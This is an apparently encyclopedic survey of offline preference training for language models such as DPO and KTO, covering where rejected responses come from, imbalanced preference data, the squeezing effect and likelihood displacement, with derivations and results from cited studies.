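# Rejected responses and imbalanced preference data in offline language model alignment

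## Preference data and the offline methods that learn from it

Offline alignment methods adjust how a large language model answers by training it on a fixed collection of responses that people or other models have already judged. They are used late in training, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training adds responses marked as worse, which supervised fine-tuning does not use. Much of the research on these methods is about how the worse responses help or harm a model, and what happens when the data lean heavily towards one kind of answer, topic or person.

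*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known offline method, DPO. The method remains in use. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 16 billion parameters that was trained with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### What a preference pair records

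Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer gives eleven minutes and adds that a bath of cold water afterwards makes the egg easier to peel. Another just gives eleven minutes. A labeller compares them and prefers the longer one. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair, in which the longer answer is the chosen response and the shorter answer is the rejected response. "Rejected" means only that the labeller preferred the other answer in the pair. The shorter answer is still correct, and some users would like it better.

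The preference labels in safety datasets are often a poor guide to whether a response is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the responses in two widely used collections. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because annotators picked the safer of two responses even when both were unsafe. One prompt in that set asks how to hide a licence plate to steal petrol, and the chosen response suggests putting the plate in the trunk. Of the 92,840 pairs across both collections, only 10,931 had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

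Those shares depend on one small model's judgement, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a second count for PKU-SafeRLHF gives a similar result. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used the dataset's own division into safe and unsafe responses, and 51,166 of the more than 300,000 pairs had one of each. That is about a sixth, close to the 16% that passed the GPT-4o-mini filter.

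### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such labels, a training method needs a rule that connects them to numbers. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward, and that the better-scoring response wins more often:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_w)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_w)} + e^{r^*(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

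Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected response (the loser) and $r^*$ the hidden reward. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the labeller is equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves this probability the same, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether both responses are good or both are bad.

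The older way to use this model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

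The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the responses that the model writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning.

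The second term penalizes the trained model for differing from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and a model that maximizes reward without the penalty can lose its variety and collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

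### The DPO loss

DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Its starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution, which mathematicians knew before DPO:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

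$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The troublesome term therefore cancels. What is left is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

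It is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. The margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response, and the DPO loss is small when margins are large:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

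*AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) uses DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to train a European Portuguese model on 478,000 preference pairs. Before the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each step then pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. With this $\beta$, once the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the margin is 0.14 and the loss is 0.63. The margin and loss are the same if the chosen response keeps its original probability and the rejected one falls to a quarter of its own.

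How faithfully does this reproduce RLHF? Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in the form of an implicit reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone and changes no comparison. So if people choose as Bradley–Terry assumes, the two methods share an optimum. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, drop that assumption. They treat the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and find that the model with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

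$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A response gains to the extent that it appears more often as chosen than as rejected. The choice of rejected responses therefore helps define the reward, and DPO can produce a quite different model from RLHF. Chosen and rejected responses are seldom drawn independently in practice, because a label compares two particular responses, but the result still shows why the origin of rejected responses matters.

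### Offline and on-policy training

An offline method learns from a fixed dataset and draws no new responses from the model during training. RLHF usually trains on new responses instead. Its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly samples responses from the model, scores them with the reward model and updates the weights. These responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. Sampling them takes time, and DPO avoids this step, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes in an overview for engineers.

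The responses in an offline dataset may come from the model being trained or from another source. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses and people then label them. Training starts from that model, so the responses are on-policy at the first step and become more off-policy as the weights change. Practitioners often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from other models. When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute reference model by first training on the chosen responses alone, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

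A method's loss does not determine whether it is offline. Pan and colleagues review versions of DPO that sample new responses from the model during training. Conversely, in *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran PPO's loss on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This offline version of PPO did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, the tie is weaker evidence that the two methods are equally effective, because neither improved much on supervised fine-tuning.

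Feedback can also label a single response as desirable or undesirable, as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button does. Ethayarajh and colleagues developed KTO to learn from these labels, which they argue are more abundant and cheaper to collect than comparisons. They also split $n$ preference pairs into $2n$ single examples. This is convenient, but it changes what the label means. The short answer about the egg, which had only lost a comparison, is now labeled undesirable.

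### Where rejected responses come from

Preference data traditionally comes from people comparing two responses side by side. For HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 samples, crowdworkers talked with a model and picked the more helpful reply, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). In the harmlessness part of the dataset, they tried to provoke bad replies and picked the more harmful one, so their pick is the response to avoid.

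Developers can also score several responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled five responses per prompt and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring, but only if the best scored at least 4 and the worst at most 3. Without a threshold like that, the two responses may not really differ in quality. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of more than 60,000 prompts, contains responses from 17 models, scored by GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found pairs in it whose two responses had the same score, so the choice of which to reject was arbitrary.

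A weaker model can supply the rejected responses, so no judge is needed. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a dataset that pairs responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and Liu and colleagues used data that pairs a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The larger model's response is presumed to be better, but nobody has checked this for each prompt.

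Some datasets make rejected responses by deliberately corrupting the chosen ones. In Code-Preference-Pairs, a set of more than 55,000 programming examples, the chosen response is a working program and the rejected response is a copy with bugs inserted. The faults in each rejected response are therefore known exactly, but they are limited to those that somebody thought to insert.

These origins seem to affect how reliable the labels are. Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four of them, which draw on human ratings, model ratings or mixtures of sources, the reward model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. The match was closer on Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. A reward model only estimates human preferences, so a mismatch does not prove that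 the label is wrong. Some mismatches may come from pairs that are close to ties. In HelpSteer, a dataset built from human ratings, the score gaps clustered around zero.

### Class imbalance and uneven composition

Class imbalance means unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. A paired dataset cannot have it, since each pair contains one chosen and one rejected response. However, the same text can appear in several pairs, so the numbers of distinct chosen and rejected texts can differ. If the best of five responses is paired with each of the other four, one text is chosen four times and four texts are rejected once each. Class imbalance can arise when labels attach to single responses, or when a method takes in several responses per prompt without pairing them. Labeling the best of those five responses desirable and the rest undesirable gives a ratio of one to four. A log of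 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can have any ratio.

A dataset has uneven composition when some topics, annotators or kinds of pair greatly outnumber others. This can happen even when chosen and rejected responses are perfectly balanced. The DPO loss is an average over pairs, so a topic that makes up half the dataset supplies half the terms. Uneven shares are normal. In the four general datasets that Djuhera and colleagues sorted by task, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6%. Pooling datasets can add to the skew because they differ so much in size. TuluDPO, itself a mixture of more than seven sources, has 272,898 pairs, while HelpSteer has 10,681 prompts.

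Labellers can also be unrepresentative, and *Large Language Models* lists a narrow population of labellers among the limits of RLHF. The types of response pair can be imbalanced too. In PKU-SafeRLHF, pairs whose responses are both safe or both unsafe outnumber pairs with one safe and one unsafe response by about five to one, so a model trained on the whole set learns mostly from comparisons between responses that do not differ in safety label.

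## What a rejected response does to the model's probabilities

Each DPO training step moves the model's weights slightly against the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one term for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, and the term for the rejected response can also change the probabilities of many other responses.

### The two parts of the DPO gradient

Let $m$ be the margin of a pair, so that the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the trained model's two log-probabilities:

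$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two derivatives gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient has a raising part, which increases the log-probability of the chosen response, and a lowering part, which decreases that of the rejected response. Both parts have the same weight, $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a measure of how badly the implicit reward misorders the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It approaches 0.1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response, and it falls to about 0.005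 when the margin reaches 3.

At this $\beta$, a margin of 3 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Small changes per token can produce this factor because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If both responses have 150 tokens, raising the probability of each chosen token by about 10% and lowering that of each rejected token by about 10% would be enough.

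*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* finds that different preference losses share the same local update directions and differ only in how they weight those directions.

The weight depends on how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved from their values under the reference model, not on how probable the responses are. A rejected response that the reference model would almost never write therefore starts with the same weight as one it writes often, although the two have very different effects on the rest of the model's probabilities.

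### Lowering one response out of four

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To see what lowering a rejected response's probability does on its own, suppose that a model can give only four responses, A to D, with independent logits and probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

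A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of response $k$ subtracts $1-p_k$ from the logit of $k$ and adds $p_i$ to the logit of every other response $i$. The most likely of the other responses therefore gets the largest logit increase. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

| Response | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
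| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

Lowering the probability of A, the most likely response, raises the probability of all the others, but lowering D's raises only A's. D loses about 0.037, while A gains 0.108. Nearly two-thirds of A's gain comes from B and C, which nobody marked as bad.

A short calculation shows when this happens. For a small step that lowers response $k$, another response $i$ gains probability only if

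$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$$

The sum of squared probabilities is large when a few responses hold most of the probability. Here it is 0.435. When the step lowers D, the threshold is 0.385, and only A exceeds it. When the step lowers A, the threshold is −0.165, which every response exceeds. The other responses are therefore most likely to lose probability when a few responses hold most of it and the rejected response is improbable.

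The raising part can cancel this effect. Suppose B is the chosen response and D the rejected one, and both parts act with weight 1. The small changes to the other logits then cancel exactly, and only B's and D's logits change, by +1 and -1. B's probability rises to 0.486, while those of A and C shrink by the same proportion, to 0.429 and 0.072.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the pattern in the table's third column the squeezing effect, where pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to the response that was already most likely. For a classifier with a softmax output and fixed input features, they prove that the option the step pushes down always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining options always gains. Whether each of the other options gains or loses depends on the starting probabilities,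 according to the threshold above.

They also simulated single steps with 50 options. When the distribution was nearly flat, pushing down one option spread its lost probability evenly over the others. In a second distribution, options 5 to 11 held most of the probability. Pushing down option 11, the most likely, moved probability mainly to options 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down option 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised option 11 and lowered every other option, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 options, and a large language model's vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens.

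The raising and lowering parts of DPO cancel in the four-response example, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that they cancel when they act on identical contexts. But a language model predicts each token from the text before it, and the chosen and rejected responses soon diverge. After that point, the two parts act on different contexts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, although they leave a detailed analysis of the interaction to future work.

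The shared weight shrinks as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, argues that it often shrinks too little to limit the damage. When the rejected response is easy to reject, the loss is small but the lowering part can remain disproportionately large and noisy. The study attributes squeezing to this unregulated part rather than to preference training as such. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), similarly attributes the effect to improper use of gradient ascent, which deliberately increases the loss on an example.

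### Evidence from language models

To predict what happens in a real network, Ren and Sutherland split the influence of one training step into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which sets the direction and strength of the update. The factor $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the model's gradients are for the training example and the observed response. The factor $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for softmax, which lowers the probability of other tokens when one token's probability rises. The equation predicts that an update on one response also shifts the probabilities of similar responses, but less strongly.

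They tested the prediction on small models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen1.5, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, unrelated sentences, and random strings of words.

Ren and Sutherland found that DPO's updates on chosen and rejected responses also affected similar text. Rejected responses lost probability faster than their rephrasings, and rephrasings of chosen responses lost it more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones. The margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing, but every kind of response they tracked ended up less likely, including the chosen ones. This is a case of likelihood displacement.

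To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland fed the model each chosen response token by token and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at every position. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. DPO had greatly increased the probability of the model's most likely next token, whether or not that token belonged to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after preference training.

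Longer supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses before DPO makes the model more confident and the rejected responses less likely, so it should worsen squeezing. Ren and Sutherland compared no fine-tuning, one epoch and ten epochs, and found that the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after more fine-tuning.

These results fit the squeezing account well, but they do not isolate the effect of lowering the rejected response's probability. Each curve combines that effect with the other part of the DPO gradient, which raises the chosen response's probability. A rise in the top tokens' probability shows only that the model has become more confident.

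### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, one remedy is to make that response more likely before DPO starts. Ren and Sutherland do this by adding the rejected responses to the supervised fine-tuning data, alongside the chosen ones. Although DPO will then train the model to avoid these responses, many of them are reasonable answers, and the weight in the DPO gradient stays high until the model separates the pair.

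They tested the remedy on a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They ran two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on one copy of the model with only the chosen responses, and on another with both the chosen and rejected responses. Both copies then received identical DPO training. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model fine-tuned on both responses.

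| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The remedy makes the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected. After DPO, the model trained with the remedy wins under both judges, although a 51.5% win rate over about 1,000 comparisons could be chance. The probabilities also change as predicted. During DPO, the probabilities of other responses fall more slowly, and the top tokens' probability drops at the start and finishes lower than in the standard procedure.

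It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from less squeezing, because the model trained on both responses also saw twice as many fine-tuning examples, and Ren and Sutherland did not report a version trained on the same amount of other text. The comparison may also understate the remedy's benefit, since they left out answers that had degenerated into repetition, which were less common with the remedy. Ordinary DPO still helped despite squeezing. After four epochs, the DPO model beat its own fine-tuned starting point in 67% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 64% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

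### Forgetting, regularization or an implicit target

Researchers disagree about what pushing responses down contributes over a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, distinguish three accounts:

- **Forgetting.** The push removes particular outputs from the model. This is its purpose in machine unlearning, where developers try to delete private, harmful or copyrighted material.
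- **Regularization.** The push restrains the raising part and stops the model from fitting the chosen responses too closely. The idea comes from older work on training with wrong labels, where some deliberate forgetting made models more robust.
- **Target shaping.** Pushing some responses down steers the model towards particular others, even though no label names them. In the four-response example, lowering D makes A the implicit target.

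Squeezing is the main theoretical support for target shaping. Wang and colleagues accept it as a description of a single update, or of training that only pushes responses down. They think Ren and Sutherland imply that it also explains a full DPO run, and they object to that use. The model changes after every step, so the response that gains probability from one downward push may not gain from the next. The part of the loss that raises the preferred response also acts at the same time and may alter or cancel the effect. A method designer who mistook the effect of one update for a lasting training signal could strengthen or weaken the wrong part of the loss.

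The results below come from the revised version of the study, which differs considerably from the first version, *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (30 November 2025).

### Endpoint probing

To test whether target shaping persists, Wang and colleagues use the final model's answers, called endpoints, as a stand-in for the hidden target. After training is complete, they have the model answer prompts it did not train on, always taking the most likely next token. They then return to checkpoints saved during training and test, for each part of the loss, whether a small step on that part alone would make the endpoints more likely.

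Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ be the average negative log-probability of the endpoints. The score for a part $\mathcal{L}$ of the training loss is the inner product of two gradients at the same checkpoint:

$$\delta(\mathcal{L}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

A positive score means that a small step on this part would move the model towards its eventual answers, and a negative score means the step would move it away from them. Because gradients add, the scores of the raising and lowering parts sum to the score of the full loss. Changes in probability do not separate in this way, so plots of probabilities alone cannot show what each part contributed.

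In the four-response example, the sign of the score matches the change in the endpoint's probability. When the step lowers D, the score is 0.215 for endpoint A, which gains probability, and −0.135 for endpoint B, which loses it.

The score is only approximate for steps of finite size. In tests on a DPO run and a PPO run, its squared correlation with the exact effect of one step was close to 1 across checkpoints. Scores near zero are less reliable because a small error can flip their sign. Training also used AdamW, which rescales gradients and carries over momentum from earlier steps, so its steps differ from the plain gradient steps that the score describes.

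To check the method, Wang and colleagues probed runs of NPO, an unlearning method that trains only on undesirable responses. The score stayed positive throughout, which supports target shaping when nothing else competes with the push against those responses. But the two gradients became steadily less aligned on the larger of the two models they tried, so the effect might not last through longer training.

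### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts in DPO

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback after supervised fine-tuning. They built one set of endpoints from held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The full DPO loss had a positive score at every checkpoint they probed, so training kept moving towards the same final answers. Most of this movement came from the part of the loss that raises the chosen response's probability. The part that lowers the rejected response's probability did not clearly shape the target.

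The result was different for endpoints built from the helpfulness prompts in HH-RLHF, which the model had not trained on. Early in training, the raising part moved the model towards its final answers and the lowering part moved it away, but later the two swapped roles. The same swap occurred in Qwen3-1.7B between steps 120 and 150, and it remained when Wang and colleagues sampled the endpoints at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

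Wang and colleagues suggest that the late effect of lowering the rejected response's probability may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning to related tasks. This remains a hypothesis, because the score shows whether an update favours the final answers but does not measure whether those answers are good. The unfamiliar prompts were also not very different from the familiar ones, since both datasets consist largely of requests for help.

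These results do not directly contradict the squeezing effect, because the two studies measure different things. Ren and Sutherland looked at the top token at each position within the chosen responses, while Wang and colleagues looked at complete answers that the final model gives to new prompts. The lowering part could make the model more confident within the training responses without consistently favouring the final model's answers to new prompts. However, the probing results do weaken the broader claim that squeezing sets a stable target throughout DPO, at least for familiar prompts.

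They also do not show whether a part with a negative score is useful. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed each part during the phase when it opposed the endpoints. They trained one set of models without the lowering part from the start. They took another set from ordinary DPO checkpoints late in training and continued without the raising part. Both changes reduced the models' win rates against their fine-tuned starting points. They conclude that each part acts as a beneficial regularizer while the other drives the model towards its final answers.

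Drawing new responses during training did not change this pattern by itself. In a single run of online DPO, where the model wrote new pairs and a reward model labelled them, the two parts swapped roles at about the same steps as before. In PPO and the related group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled response against others to the same prompt, the lowering part opposed the endpoints throughout, and the full loss showed no steady movement towards them in most settings. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that the lowering part keeps the model exploring alternatives. In on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own text, the lowering part favoured the endpoints throughout. The training objective seems to matter more than whether the data are on-policy.

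### Changing the balance during training

The swap in roles led Wang and colleagues to vary the weights of the two parts over time. Their controlled DPO uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the raising part, $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ is the lowering part and $t$ is the training step. Setting $\lambda_t$ to one half gives ordinary DPO. In the controlled version, $\lambda_t$ stays at 0 until a chosen step, rises in a straight line to 1 and then stays there. For Qwen3-1.7B the rise runs from step 100 to step 200. The model therefore starts by only raising chosen responses and finishes by only lowering rejected ones, although the weight on each pair still depends on both.

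OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the models' responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Ordinary DPO beat the fine-tuned starting model in 72.1% of comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B and 67.1% for Llama3-8B. Several alternative schedules scored 83.6–87.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 69.5–77.5% for Llama3-8B, so the gains did not depend on one exact schedule. The main comparisons averaged three training runs and also favoured the controlled version on Pythia-2.8B. Similar adjustments to PPO and GRPO improved scores on preference, tool-use and mathematics tests.

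The judge's win rates were not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain. The results also fit poorly with the regularization account, because the successful schedule for Qwen3-1.7B drops the lowering part early and the raising part late, much as the two harmful ablations did. One difference is that controlled DPO doubles the weight of the remaining part, while the ablations left it unchanged. Some of the harm in the ablations may therefore have come from a weaker overall training signal rather than from the loss of a useful restraint. An ablation that also doubled the remaining part's weight would help separate the two explanations.

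## Why the preferred response can lose probability too

DPO can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when the training loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall.

The loss can decrease even as the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the margin. If the chosen response's probability halves, the margin still grows if the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. But this does not explain why training would lower the chosen response's probability, since every DPO step contains a part that raises it.

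Later studies have found the same fall in other settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found it in Pythia-410M trained on HH-RLHF, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. The fall also tends to persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three.

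### Independent logits rule out the fall

Suppose, as in the earlier four-response example, that every response has its own logit. A DPO step then adds $c$ to the chosen logit, takes $c$ from the rejected one and leaves the others alone, where $c$ is the learning rate times the shared weight $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities, and let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be vectors with a 1 for the chosen and the rejected response respectively and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the chosen log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_w - p$, so a small step changes that log-probability by

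$$\Delta \log p_w \approx c\,(e_w - p)^{\top}(e_w - e_l) = c\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

This is always positive, because $p_w$ is less than 1. If the chosen response B has probability 0.25 and the rejected response D has probability 0.05, a step with $c = 0.1$ should raise B's log-probability by 0.080. The exact increase is 0.079. Larger steps cannot reverse the sign, because raising one response's logit and lowering another's always increases the first response's probability.

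Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with a fixed internal representation of the prompt. Ren and Sutherland analysed the squeezing effect in the same setting, so squeezing does not fully explain displacement. The cause must be something missing from a model with independent logits. In a real network, the same weights produce the probabilities of both responses, every token in them, and the responses to other prompts.

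### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small DPO step does when the two responses share weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the model's weights. Then

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^{\top} g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx c\,\big(g_w^{\top} g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

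The change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen response's change minus the rejected response's change is $c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap between them does not shrink. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product $g_w^{\top} g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected gradient to be longer. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the inner product is 1.2. The chosen log-probability then falls by $0.2c$ and the rejected one by $2.8c$.

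If the chosen response has the larger gradient, the same overlap can make both responses more likely. This is a concern in safety training, where the aim is to stop the model from giving the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which would explain why both responses so often become less likely.

The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses overlap when the responses share text. Pal and colleagues (2024), as discussed by Razin and colleagues, showed in controlled settings that pairs differing by only a few tokens can cause displacement. Yuan and colleagues trace the effect token by token. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected response differs only in starting with "Negative". At the differing word, the chosen token gains probability, much as it would with independent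 logits. The displacement comes from the shared words that follow, because DPO raises their probability after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative".

These two pushes can differ in size. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The upward push on the word's logit is proportional to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and the downward push is proportional to $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If the two contexts fully share their logits, the net push is downward, so "sentiment" becomes less likely in the chosen response too. Yuan and colleagues prove that a longer shared ending lowers the chosen response's probability further, assuming that the model is more certain of the shared words after the chosen token. Shared words before the difference have identical contexts, so the pushes on them cancel.

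Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early open model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response gained probability. When both responses shared a short ending, the chosen one lost some probability, and with the longer ending above it lost more. The gradients of the two sentiment words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were closely aligned. However, the inner product never crossed the threshold in the cases where the chosen response lost probability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their small-step approximation was too loose. The experiment therefore supports the predicted pattern but not the exact condition for the chosen response to lose probability.

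### Similar hidden embeddings

Razin and colleagues produced displacement with single-token responses, so shared endings are not its only cause. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

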